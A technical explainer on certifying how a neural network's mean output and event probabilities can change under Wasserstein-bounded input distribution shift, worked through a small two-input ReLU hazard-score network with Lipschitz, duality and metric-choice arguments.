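# Bounding how a neural network's outputs change under Wasserstein shifts in its inputs, using Lipschitz constants

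## The question, the definitions and the example network

An ordinary trained neural network is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output, and any randomness in its outputs comes from its inputs. A claim such as "the average score is 0.4" therefore depends on the probability distribution of the inputs as well as on the network. Engineers often take that distribution from a simulator or from a probabilistic program, a program that makes random choices and so defines a distribution over its possible results. The inputs in real use follow a different distribution. For example, lenses get dirty, the weather differs from the simulated weather, and whoever wrote the simulator had to guess some of its settings. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

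One way to extend a claim about a network's outputs from one input distribution to another uses two numbers. A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Their product bounds how much the average output can change between the two distributions. Most of the difficulty lies in justifying the two numbers and identifying which quantities their product does not bound.

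The reference distribution, P, is the input distribution used in the analysis, and the shifted distribution, Q, is the input distribution in use. Computing quantities under P is already a research field. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output meets its safety constraints when the input follows a given distribution. The question here is how much a quantity that is correct under P can change under Q, when all we know about Q is that it is near P.

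### Neural parts in world models

The question matters for safety arguments that rely on a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee relative to this model, for example an upper bound on the probability of violating a safety specification. The paper calls probabilistic programs a promising formalism for world models and says developers should assume that distributional shift will occur. A probability computed inside the model applies under P, but safety after a shift depends on the probability under Q.

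Neural networks enter these models at several points. *Pyro* (Bingham, 2018) described a probabilistic programming language in which a network inside the program can set the parameters of its random choices. *Scenic* (2020) described a language whose programs define distributions over traffic scenes, and used a neural car detector downstream to find the cars in images the program generated. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow networks in the specification, as learned tests for concepts that are hard to define by hand.

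In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a neural renderer that turns a vehicle's state and a few physical conditions, such as the lighting, into a camera image, which a neural controller then acts on. Their verifier covers every condition in a specified range, so it needs no probabilities for them. But they say that the guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the model is faithful. A Wasserstein radius is one way to quantify how closely the model matches the real system.

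In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple alternative to using a distance between distributions. If the world model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of n steps, then a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. With δ = 0.01 and 100 steps, this bound is about 0.37. The formula suits a model that is exactly right most of the time. But a simulator whose lighting is always slightly off is wrong at every step, so δ = 1 and the bound is zero. Distances between distributions are designed for small, constant errors like this.

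None of this yet applies to the largest models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that quantitative and formal techniques could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, given the models and methods of the time.

### The example network

The worked numbers all come from one network, small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and returns

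f(x) = relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 + x2 − 1),

where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Write s for the sum x1 + x2. The output is 0 when s is negative, equals s when s lies between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 above that. It may help to think of x1 and x2 as two sensor readings and of f as a hazard score.

Under P the two inputs are independent and normal, each with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Their sum s is then normal with mean 0.4 and standard deviation √2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.141.

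The two quantities of interest are the mean score and the probability that the score exceeds 0.8. The mean score under P is 0.400, since the flattening at 0 and 1 changes the mean of s by only about 0.0001. The 0.8 threshold is 0.4/0.141 = 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of exceeding it under P is 0.0023, or about one input in 430.

Both numbers describe the pushforward of P through f, which is the distribution of f's output when its input follows P. Here the pushforward is a bell curve centred at 0.4, except that the probability in its tails below 0 and above 1 is moved to those endpoints. This puts probability 0.0023 at exactly 0 and about 0.00001 at exactly 1.

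### Distances between distributions

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is defined using a distance between single inputs, called the ground metric and written d(x, y). The example uses Euclidean distance, so the inputs (0.2, 0.2) and (0.23, 0.24) are 0.05 apart.

A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of two inputs, X and Y, in which X on its own follows P and Y on its own follows Q. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) compares P and Q to two piles of sand. The coupling is then a transport plan, which specifies how much of the sand at each place in one pile goes to each place in the other.

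There are usually many plans. Suppose, on a line, that P puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, while Q puts half at 0.1 and half at 1.1. One plan moves each half to the right by 0.1, so the mean distance is 0.1. Another sends the mass at 0 to 1.1 and the mass at 1 back to 0.1, so the mean distance is 1.0. Drawing X and Y independently is also a valid coupling, with a mean distance of 0.55.

The Wasserstein distances take the best plan, and they differ in how they total up its journeys:

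W1(P, Q) = the smallest possible value of E[d(X, Y)]

W2(P, Q) = the smallest possible value of √E[d(X, Y)²]

W∞(P, Q) = the smallest possible value of the maximum of d(X, Y)

Each definition takes a minimum over all couplings, and the maximum in the last one excludes journeys of probability zero. In the example on the line, all three distances are 0.1. Because the distances are minima, any coupling gives an upper bound, as Panaretos and Zemel (2018) point out in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*. An engineer who can describe one way of turning simulated inputs into real ones therefore has an upper bound on the distance, even if it isn't the best way.

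The three distances differ greatly when a few inputs move a long way. For example, if P puts all its mass on the single input (0.2, 0.2), and Q puts 99% there and 1% at a point 5 units away, only one plan exists. The mean distance is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, the root-mean-square distance is √(0.01 × 25) = 0.5, and the maximum is 5. The table compares this case with two changes to the example's own P.

| Change | W1 | W2 | W∞ |
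|---|---|---|---|
| Every input moves 0.05 in the same direction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Each coordinate's standard deviation grows from 0.1 to 0.135 | 0.044 | 0.0495 | infinite |
| All mass starts at one point; 1% of it moves 5 units | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |

The W2 entry in the middle row follows from Panaretos and Zemel's closed formula for normal distributions. For two independent coordinates that share a standard deviation, the formula reduces to the square root of (distance between the means)² + 2 × (difference in standard deviations)², which here is √2 × 0.035. The W∞ entry is infinite even though the change is mild. Widening a normal distribution moves each point outward in proportion to its distance from the centre, and a normal distribution has points arbitrarily far out, so the distance moved has no finite maximum. Almost no mass moves very far, but W∞ does not depend on how much mass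 does.

### Why the W1 ball is the largest

In every row the numbers never decrease from left to right, and W1 ≤ W2 ≤ W∞ holds in general. To prove this, let D be the random distance d(X, Y) under any coupling. Variance cannot be negative, so E[D²] ≥ (E[D])², and the mean of D is at most its root-mean-square, which is at most its maximum. W1 is at most the mean distance under every coupling, so it is also at most the root-mean-square distance, including under the coupling where that distance is smallest. Hence W1 ≤ W2, and the same step with the maximum gives W2 ≤ W∞. Kuhn and colleagues prove the general version, for every pair of exponents, with Jensen's inequality.

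The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P contains every distribution within distance ε of P. Because W1 ≤ W2 ≤ W∞, the W∞ ball lies inside the W2 ball, which lies inside the W1 ball. With ε = 0.05, the first row of the table is in all three balls, though only on the edge, the second row is in the W1 and W2 balls, and the third row is in the W1 ball alone.

"Q is within 0.05 of P in W1" is the weakest of the three assumptions and so the easiest to defend, but it also admits the most distributions, including those that move a small share of the inputs a very long way. A bound proved for the whole W1 ball also holds in the two smaller balls, while one proved only for the W∞ ball does not cover the last two rows of the table.

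### The Lipschitz constant

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of f if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y) for every pair of inputs x and y.

Any number larger than a valid L is also valid, and the smallest one gives the sharpest bounds. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) restates the standard rule that, for a smooth function with a single output under Euclidean distance, the smallest L is the maximum length of the gradient. The example network has kinks at s = 0 and s = 1, but the rule still applies because the network is continuous and made of flat pieces. Its gradient is (1, 1) between the kinks and zero outside them. The length of (1, 1) is √2, so L = √2 ≈ 1.414. As a check, moving from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3) covers a distance of 0.141 and raises the score by 0.2, a ratio of exactly √2.

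The Lipschitz constant depends on both the function and the ground metric. The same network has L = 1 if distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates, and L = 2 if distance is the larger of those changes. Either metric is valid, but the Wasserstein radius must use the same metric as the constant. For example, multiplying L = 1 from the first metric by the Euclidean distance of 0.141 between the two inputs above gives a bound of 0.141 on the rise in the score, but the score rises by 0.2.

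The exact constant for this network takes one line of arithmetic. It can't be calculated so directly for a network with many layers, and sampling pairs of inputs gives only an estimate that may be too low. A certified constant is a proven upper bound, but such bounds tend to be loose. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) mentions earlier bounds on a model's average loss under Wasserstein shift that rely on a Lipschitz constant, and objects that this constant becomes extremely large for deep networks. The objection is serious because a bound with an enormous L may be useless even though it is correct.

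### The two questions

Let Q be any distribution in the W1 ball of radius ε = 0.05 around P, with Euclidean distance as the ground metric. The radius is half the standard deviation of a single input, so the shift is noticeable but not dramatic. The two questions are how large the mean score can be under Q, and how large the probability of a score above 0.8 can be.

Kuhn and colleagues call a problem of this form "nature's subproblem". Their survey covers distributionally robust optimization, in which a decision-maker picks the action that does best against the worst distribution in such a ball. Here the network is already fixed, so the only remaining problem is to find the worst distribution.

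Both questions concern averages, because a probability is the mean of an indicator function, which here equals 1 where the score exceeds 0.8 and 0 everywhere else. The score has Lipschitz constant √2, so its mean can change by at most this constant times the radius, or about 0.071. This bound doesn't extend to the probability, because the indicator has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its value differs by 1 between inputs on opposite sides of the line x1 + x2 = 0.8, and those inputs can be arbitrarily close together.

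## The bound on an expected output

The 0.071 limit on the change in the mean score follows from a four-line argument about pairs of inputs. The argument doesn't depend on f being a neural network, so it holds for any function with a finite Lipschitz constant L and a finite mean under P.

### From a coupling to the bound

Take any coupling (X, Y) of P and Q. Then

|E_Q f − E_P f| = |E[f(Y)] − E[f(X)]|

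= |E[f(Y) − f(X)]|

≤ E|f(Y) − f(X)|

≤ L × E[d(X, Y)].

The first line holds because X has marginal distribution P and Y has marginal distribution Q. The second combines the two means into one, which requires X and Y to have a joint distribution. The third takes absolute values, so increases in the output no longer cancel decreases. The last applies the Lipschitz condition to each pair.

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the coupling, so we can pick the coupling with the smallest mean distance, which is W1(P, Q). Hence

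|E_Q f − E_P f| ≤ L × W1(P, Q),

and the right-hand side is at most Lε for every Q in the W1 ball of radius ε. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, state the bound in this form.

For the example network, L = √2 and ε = 0.05, so the mean score under Q is between 0.400 − 0.071 = 0.329 and 0.400 + 0.071 = 0.471. Moving every input by 0.05 in the direction (1, 1) adds 0.035 to each coordinate and 0.071 to their sum, which raises the mean score to less than 0.0001 below the upper bound. The gap comes from the few inputs whose score is already flat at 0 or 1.

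Other shifts of similar size have almost no effect on the mean score. Moving every input by 0.05 in the direction (1, −1) leaves the sum, and so the score, unchanged. Widening each coordinate's standard deviation to 0.135 gives a W1 distance of 0.044, so the bound allows a change of 0.062. The mean score changes by only about 0.001 because the rises and falls cancel. The bound has to cover the worst distribution in the ball, and most others change the mean score much less.

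Overestimating L loosens the bound. A common way to certify L is to multiply one number per layer, which for this network gives 2.83, twice the true value. The bound on the mean score is then 0.541. Retraining can lower L only to a limited extent. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) uses the same inequality to show that, with high probability, a two-layer network with bounded weights and k hidden neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k) to fit n random points with arbitrary labels.

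The bound also becomes vacuous when the radius is large. At ε = 0.5 and L = √2, it is 1.107, but the score never exceeds 1.

A similar bound holds for functions with small jumps. Gao and Kleywegt prove that if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y) + M for every pair of inputs, then the mean changes by at most Lε + M. Suppose the system rounds the hazard score to two decimals. The rounded score has no finite Lipschitz constant, but rounding changes each score by at most 0.005, so the condition holds with M = 0.01. The mean rounded score can therefore change by at most 0.081. For an indicator, M would have to be 1, which makes the bound useless because the mean of an indicator can't change by more than 1 anyway.

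### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

The derivation fixes a function and bounds the difference between its two means. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality instead fixes P and Q and looks across all functions:

W1(P, Q) = sup of E_P g − E_Q g over all functions g with Lipschitz constant 1.

Here "sup" means the least upper bound, which is the maximum whenever a maximum exists.

The bound on the mean score needs only the easy direction, that the means of any 1-Lipschitz function g under the two input distributions differ by at most W1. The coupling argument with L = 1 already proves this, and the result applies to any f with Lipschitz constant L > 0 because f/L is 1-Lipschitz. The hard direction is that we can choose g to make the difference as close to W1 as we like.

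Kuhn and colleagues prove the hard direction from a more general theorem about transport costs, by which W1 is the largest value of E_P g − E_Q h over pairs of functions with g(x) − h(y) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y. For a fixed h, the best g is the largest one allowed, and its value at each x is the smallest value of h(y) + d(x, y) over all y. When x moves, each of these sums changes by at most the distance moved, and so does the smallest of them, so the best g has Lipschitz constant 1. For such a g, the smallest h allowed is g itself, so the pair reduces to a single function.

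The hard direction shows that the bound can't be improved if L is all we know about the network f. For any P and Q, some function with Lipschitz constant L has means under P and Q that differ by L × W1, or by an amount as close to that as we like.

Duality also helps to compute W1, because any coupling gives an upper bound and any function with Lipschitz constant 1 gives a lower bound. For the widening from 0.1 to 0.135, moving each point straight outward gives the upper bound of 0.044 used above. The distance of an input from the centre (0.2, 0.2) is a function with Lipschitz constant 1, and its mean grows from 0.125 to 0.169. This gives a lower bound of 0.044, which matches the upper bound, so the figure is exact.

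### The exact worst case over a ball

A second duality gives the exact worst case for one particular f. For a W1 ball of radius ε around P,

sup of E_Q f over the ball = inf over λ ≥ 0 of λε + E_P[f_λ(X)],

where f_λ(x) = sup over x′ of f(x′) − λ d(x, x′).

Here "inf" is the greatest lower bound, and λ can be read as a penalty per unit of distance. Then f_λ(x) is the highest score any input can have after subtracting λ times its distance from x.

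Every λ gives a valid upper bound. By the definition of f_λ, f(Y) ≤ f_λ(X) + λ d(X, Y) for any inputs X and Y. Averaging this inequality over an optimal coupling of P and Q gives E_Q f ≤ E_P[f_λ(X)] + λε for every Q in the ball.

It is harder to prove that the bound with the best λ equals the worst-case expectation. Gao and Kleywegt prove this for upper semicontinuous functions (those that take the higher value at any jump) that grow no faster than a constant times the distance. Their theorem covers any reference distribution and, with the distance replaced by its pth power, W_p balls for any finite p. It also covers the indicator of a closed event, which will matter for event probabilities.

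Setting λ = L in the dual expression gives the Lipschitz bound. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then f(x′) − L d(x, x′) is at most f(x), with equality when x′ = x. So f_L = f, and the dual expression becomes Lε + E_P f. A smaller λ sometimes gives a smaller bound.

We can work out the dual by hand for the example network. When λ is below √2, moving any input on the slope to where the score reaches 1 raises the score by more than the penalty, which is λ times the distance moved. The mean distance to the line x1 + x2 = 1 is 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.424, so E_P[f_λ(X)] is close to 1 − 0.424λ. When λ is √2 or more, no move raises the score by more than the penalty, so f_λ = f.

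| Price λ | Bound at ε = 0.05 | Bound at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.626 | 1.076 |
| 1.41 | 0.471 | 1.107 |
| 2.83 | 0.541 | 1.814 |

At ε = 0.05 the optimal dual multiplier is √2, so 0.471 is the exact worst case. At ε = 0.5 the optimal multiplier is 0, which gives the trivial bound of 1. That bound is also exact, because moving inputs by an average of 0.5 is enough to raise every score to 1. The Lipschitz bound is vacuous at this radius, as is any other valid upper bound. The optimal multiplier switches from √2 to 0 at ε ≈ 0.42, the mean distance from the inputs to the nearest point where the score is 1.

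Gao and Kleywegt's proof also shows how to build a worst-case distribution. If the penalty per unit of distance is slightly below its optimal value, the inputs move too far on average for the budget, and if it is slightly above, they don't move far enough. Mixing the two resulting plans in the right proportion uses the budget exactly. Here the plan with the lower penalty moves every input on the slope to a score of 1, and the plan with the higher penalty moves nothing. Applying the lower-penalty plan to about 12% of the inputs on the slope uses a mean distance of 0.05 and raises the mean score by the full 0.071.

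This distribution looks nothing like the small translation described earlier, although the two have almost the same mean score.

### Fixing the price in advance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used the dual in another way. They usually measure the cost of a move by squared distance, so a limit of ρ on the mean cost describes a W2 ball of radius √ρ. They fix the price, which they call γ, and do not search for the best one. Their certificate for a fixed loss function f is

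γρ + E_P[sup over x′ of f(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖²].

It is valid at every radius, for the same reason that every λ is valid above.

In the example, a W2 radius of 0.05 means ρ = 0.05² = 0.0025. A move of length t incurs a penalty of γt² and raises the score by at most √2 × t, so the net gain is at most 1/(2γ). With γ = 10, the certificate is at most 0.400 + 0.025 + 0.050 = 0.475. The best choice is γ ≈ 14.1, which gives 0.471 again, and other values of γ give a looser but still valid bound.

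For a deep network, the inner maximum is hard to compute. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction of steepest increase, may stop at a local peak and return too small a value. The resulting "certificate" may then be below the true worst case.

Sinha and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient with respect to the input has a finite Lipschitz constant M. M limits how sharply the loss can curve upward, while the penalty curves downward more sharply as γ grows. Under their scaling of the cost, any γ above M gives the penalised loss a single peak, which gradient ascent finds efficiently.

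A ReLU network doesn't meet this assumption because its gradient jumps at every kink. The paper proves that finding the worst input perturbation for such a network is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. It recommends smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the kink with a curve.

A large γ also corresponds to a small radius ρ. For a given γ, the certificate is tightest when ρ equals the mean transport cost of the moves that solve the inner maximisation. Sinha and colleagues tested a small ELU network on synthetic two-dimensional data and found the certificate almost tight near that radius. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their chosen γ guaranteed that the inner problem had a single peak for 98% of the training images, but gave no such guarantee for the other 2%. They say that for larger radii their training method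 becomes a heuristic, like the alternatives.

They also add an error term because they know P only through samples, and they concede that the resulting bounds may be too large for security-critical use. The term is unnecessary when P is a known distribution, as in the example, but the mean under P must still be computed.

### When the Lipschitz bound is exact

Kuhn and colleagues prove that if f is convex and Lipschitz and the inputs can lie anywhere in the space, the worst case over a W1 ball equals E_P f + Lε, where L is the smallest Lipschitz constant of f. (A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph.) Their proof moves a share q of the mass a distance ε/q in the direction of steepest increase. As q shrinks, fewer inputs move and they move further, so the mean distance stays at ε.

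To see why this works, let f(x) = relu(x − 10) on the line, with all of P's mass at 0 and ε = 0.05. Moving all the mass by 0.05 doesn't change the mean of f, because f is flat there. Moving one thousandth of the mass by 50 raises the mean by 0.04, and moving one ten-thousandth by 500 raises it by 0.049. The rise approaches Lε = 0.05 without reaching it, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the supremum is usually not attained for this class of functions.

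The proof therefore depends on inputs that may be impossible in practice. If a sensor can only report values between 0 and 20, the most damaging plan in this example moves 0.0025 of the probability mass to 20. The mean rises by 0.025, half the Lipschitz bound. Pixel values and most physical measurements have limits like this, so the bound may be loose for real systems even when the loss is convex.

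Convexity isn't necessary for the bound to be exact either. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) uses the condition that f attains its Lipschitz constant at infinity, meaning that the average slope of f between two points very far apart can be close to L. The example network is not convex and is flat at infinity, but its bound is exact up to ε ≈ 0.42, because almost all of P's mass starts where f is steepest and can move uphill without leaving that region.

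A small example from Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, shows how the bound can fail to be exact at every radius. Let all of P's mass sit at x = 2, and let the loss be

ℓ(x) = |x| when |x| ≤ 1, and ½|x| + ½ otherwise.

The loss has slope 1 near the origin and slope ½ further out, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. It equals 1.5 at x = 2 and rises at slope ½ to the right of that point. To the left, it falls to 0 and then rises again, but it is still only 1 at x = −1, where the steep part ends. So ℓ(x′) ≤ 1.5 + ½|x′ − 2| for every x′, and averaging this over any coupling shows that the worst-case expected loss is at most 1.5 + ε/2. Moving all the mass to 2 + ε attains this bound.

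The Lipschitz bound is 1.5 + ε, so it overstates the possible increase by a factor of two. The dual gives the correct value at λ = ½. If P's mass were at 0 instead, it could move along the steep part immediately, and the Lipschitz bound would be exact for every ε up to 1. Whether the bound is exact therefore depends on the function, the radius, and where P puts its mass.

### A separate slope for each input

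The kinked loss suggests replacing the single constant with one that depends on the starting point. Suppose that for each input x there is a number L(x) with

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L(x) × d(x, x′) for every x′.

The coupling argument then gives |E_Q f − E_P f| ≤ E[L(X) d(X, Y)]. Hölder's inequality bounds the mean of a product by separate averages of its two factors. For p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

E[L(X) d(X, Y)] ≤ (E[L(X)^q])^(1/q) × (E[d(X, Y)^p])^(1/p).

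Choosing the coupling that is best for W_p, we get

|E_Q f − E_P f| ≤ (E_P[L(X)^q])^(1/q) × W_p(P, Q).

The first factor is the L^q(P) norm of the slope. For a W1 ball, q is infinite and the norm is the largest slope that occurs under P, ignoring any set of inputs with probability zero. For a W2 ball it is the root-mean-square slope, and for a W∞ ball it is the average slope. The norms differ because a W1 ball limits only the average distance moved, so all the movement can be concentrated on the few inputs where it changes the output most. A W∞ ball limits how far each input moves, so moving some inputs less doesn't allow others to move further.

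This gains almost nothing for the example's own P, since L(x) = √2 for all but about 0.2% of the inputs. It helps more when most inputs lie away from the slope. Suppose, for this one calculation, that P puts 90% of its mass at (−0.5, −0.5), where the score is 0, and 10% at (0.2, 0.2). Then L(x) is √2 at the second point but only 0.707 at the first, because the steepest average climb from the first point reaches a score of 1 over a distance of 1.414.

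| Assumption, with radius 0.05 | Slope that enters the bound | Largest change in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| W1 ball | 1.414 (steepest) | 0.071 |
| W2 ball | 0.806 (root-mean-square) | 0.040 |
| W∞ ball | 0.778 (average) | 0.039 |
| W∞ ball, counting only moves of up to 0.05 | 0.141 (average) | 0.007 |

In the last row, L(x) only has to cover nearby points, because no input moves further than 0.05 in a W∞ ball. The input at (−0.5, −0.5) can't reach the slope, so its local L(x) is zero. For a bounded, closed input space, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst mean over a W∞ ball exactly equals the mean, under P, of the highest value that f takes within ε of each input. In W1 and W2 balls, a little mass may travel a long way, so L(x) can't be limited to nearby points.

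For the same reason, L(x) can be larger than the length of the gradient at x. An input with x1 + x2 = −0.01 has gradient zero, but a move of 0.05 can raise its score to 0.061. For a smooth function and a small radius, the gradient gives only the leading term of the worst-case increase. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) proves that, when P is a set of samples, the worst case is at least E_P f plus ε times the L^q norm of the gradient, minus a correction of higher order in ε. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives an upper bound that matches the worst case to first order.

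We can derive such an upper bound for W2. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant M, then f(x′) is at most f(x) plus the gradient's length times d(x, x′), plus ½M d(x, x′)². Averaging over the best coupling gives

E_Q f ≤ E_P f + ε × (root-mean-square gradient length) + ½Mε².

So a proven limit on curvature lets us compute a certified bound from ordinary gradients. The bound is most useful when the root-mean-square gradient is much smaller than L and M isn't very large.

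### Losses and deep classifiers

Engineers often care about a loss, which compares the output with a correct label y, rather than the output itself. The same bound applies if the loss is a Lipschitz function of the input. For the hazard score, suppose y is a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is (f(x) − y)². Its slope with respect to the score is at most 2, so its Lipschitz constant with respect to the input is at most 2√2. If the labels stay fixed, the mean loss can therefore change by at most 0.141 at ε = 0.05.

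This works only because the score is bounded. If the loss were x² on the whole line, with P's mass at 0, moving one ten-thousandth of the mass by 500 would stay within the same W1 budget and raise the mean loss by 25. Moving smaller shares further could raise it without limit. Gao and Kleywegt conclude that the order p of the Wasserstein ball must be high enough to match the loss's growth. For a quadratic loss, p must be at least 2.

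Labels can shift as well as inputs. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) measures distance between labelled inputs as d(x, x′) + κ × (distance between labels), where κ sets how much a change in label adds to the distance. With the absolute error |f(x) − y| and the example network, the Lipschitz constant in this metric is the larger of √2 and 1/κ. When κ is at least 0.71, allowing labels to shift doesn't raise the constant. Below that, changing the label increases the loss most per unit of distance, and the constant rises to 1/κ.

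The paper's main result concerns deep classifiers. The hidden layers map an input to a list of features, and this map has Lipschitz constant A. The last layer turns the features into a probability for each class. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

Suppose a coupling of P and Q has mean distance ε, and the hidden layers have Lipschitz constant A. Applying the hidden layers to both inputs gives a coupling of the two feature distributions with mean distance at most Aε, provided that label distances, weighted by κ in input space, are weighted by κA in feature space. Every Q in the input ball therefore produces a feature distribution within a ball of radius Aε. The loss is convex in the features, though usually not in the input, so the exact duality for convex losses applies in feature space. For large κ, the worst mean loss is at most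 the mean loss under P plus ε × A × B, where B is the Lipschitz constant of the last layer and the loss together.

That final formula also follows directly from multiplying Lipschitz constants. Cranko and colleagues add an exact solution of the problem in feature space, including the case where labels can change at a finite cost. They criticise Sinha and colleagues' certificate as difficult to work with in practice. Their own is simpler to compute once A is certified, but it needs a bound on the steepest slope of all the hidden layers, whereas the penalty method depends on how the loss behaves around each sample.

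In their paper, they state that B is at most the operator norm of the last layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. With Euclidean distance for both inputs and outputs, this bound can be too small by a factor of √2. For example, with a single feature z and two classes with scores z and −z, the weight matrix has operator norm √2. But the loss for the first class is log(1 + e^(−2z)), whose slope approaches 2 in size when z is very negative. The corresponding bound by Le and colleagues includes the extra √2.

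The split also introduces some slack. The feature ball can contain distributions that no distribution of real inputs would produce, and the worst one in the ball may be one of these. The bound is then exact for the last layer but too high for the network as a whole.

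## Choosing the distance and justifying the radius

The worked examples so far assumed a radius of 0.05. In practice, an engineer has to justify the radius with evidence. The radius has no meaning until the engineer also chooses a ground metric and an order for the Wasserstein distance.

### Units, scaling and norms

Suppose a steering controller takes a car's lateral position in metres and its heading in radians. Euclidean distance adds squared metres to squared radians, so switching from metres to centimetres changes which inputs count as close. Dividing each coordinate by a chosen scale removes the units, and the choice of scale affects how tight the bound is.

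Suppose the controller's output rises by 0.5 per metre of position and by 2 per radian of heading, and the shift raises every position by 0.1 m and every heading by 0.01 rad. The output then rises by 0.07. In the original units, the Lipschitz constant L is 2.06 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.1005, so their product, the bound, is 0.207. If we divide positions by 0.1 m and headings by 0.01 rad, L becomes 0.054, the distance becomes 1.41 and the bound falls to 0.076. Dividing each coordinate by the size of its expected shift is therefore a sensible way to scale the inputs.

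Another option is to define the distance by multiplying the change in each coordinate by a certified limit on the network's slope in that coordinate and adding the results. Here the distance would be 0.5 times the change in metres plus 2 times the change in radians. L is then 1, and the bound is exactly 0.07.

The way we combine the coordinates also matters. The table gives the bound for the example network, whose constant depends on the norm.

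| Shift | Actual rise in x1 + x2 | Sum of changes (L = 1) | Euclidean (L = √2) | Largest change (L = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors read 0.04 too high | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One sensor reads 0.04 too high | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.057 | 0.08 |

The sum gives the tightest bound for this network when only one sensor drifts. If we know only that neither sensor is off by more than 0.04, every norm gives the same bound, 0.08.

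The differences are much larger for images. Adding 0.01 to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit moves the image by 0.01 in the maximum norm and by 0.28 in the Euclidean norm. In d dimensions the Euclidean distance can be up to √d times the maximum-norm distance, or 28 times here. Since L and ε must use the same metric, an engineer with a Euclidean L and a maximum-norm radius has to multiply the radius by 28 before multiplying it by L.

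### Discrete variables and labels

Some inputs have no natural distance, such as a weather variable whose only values are "dry" and "rain". One option is to set the distance between the two values to infinity. Every coupling with a finite mean distance must then pair inputs that have the same weather, so the Wasserstein distance is infinite unless P and Q have the same proportion of rainy inputs. This restriction may be reasonable for a variable the operator controls, such as the camera model, but not for the weather.

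The other option is to add a finite distance κ for each switch to the distance between the remaining inputs. If it rains in 10% of cases under P and 15% under Q, at least 5% of the mass has to switch, which adds 0.05κ to the mean distance. If switching the weather alone changes the score by at most 0.3, and L = √2 for the other inputs, then √2 remains a valid constant as long as κ is at least 0.3/√2 = 0.212. At that value, the switch adds √2 × 0.05 × 0.212 = 0.015 to the bound, which is 5% of 0.3. A larger κ only increases the radius, while a smaller one requires a larger L. The same trade-off applies to the distance between different labels in Cranko and colleagues' metric.

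### Which order to use

W∞ suits a shift with a hard limit, such as a sensor offset that never exceeds a stated tolerance. W1 suits a shift in which a few inputs may move far, such as one caused by a loose connection. The choice matters even more for event probabilities, because a W∞ bound limits how far every input can move, so distant inputs cannot enter the event.

Real systems often have both kinds of shift. Suppose calibration drift moves 99.6% of inputs by at most 0.03 units and a fault moves the other 0.4% by up to 5 units. The mean distance moved is at most 0.996 × 0.03 + 0.004 × 5 ≈ 0.050, which justifies the radius in the running example. For the same shift, the upper bounds on W2 and W∞ are 0.32 and 5.

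When the output is bounded, we can get a tighter bound by capping the ground metric. The hazard score can't change by more than 1, so its change is at most √2 times the smaller of the Euclidean distance and 0.707. This capped distance is also a valid metric, and the score still has L = √2 under it. A faulty input now counts as at most 0.707 away instead of 5, so the radius falls to 0.033 and the bound on the change in the mean score falls from 0.071 to 0.046.

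### Known limits and paired records

A radius is easiest to justify when each perturbation has a known limit. If each sensor reading in deployment equals the simulated reading plus an error of at most 0.035, we can pair each simulated input with its perturbed version. This pairing is a coupling in which paired inputs are at most √2 × 0.035 ≈ 0.0495 apart, so W∞ and W1 are both at most 0.0495. The bound holds even if the errors depend on the input or on each other, because it uses only their maximum size. However, it assumes that the simulator is right about everything except the sensor error.

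Sometimes we know the whole distribution of the errors. Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, study this case when the data are noisy but the guarantee has to hold for the noise-free inputs. They say that enlarging the ball around the noisy data until it covers the noise can be overly conservative. They instead keep the smaller ball and admit every noise-free distribution that would fall inside it after adding the noise. By the triangle inequality, these distributions all lie in a larger ball whose radius is the original radius plus the mean size of the noise, so the worst case over them can't exceed the worst case over that ball. The improvement depends on having the right noise model.

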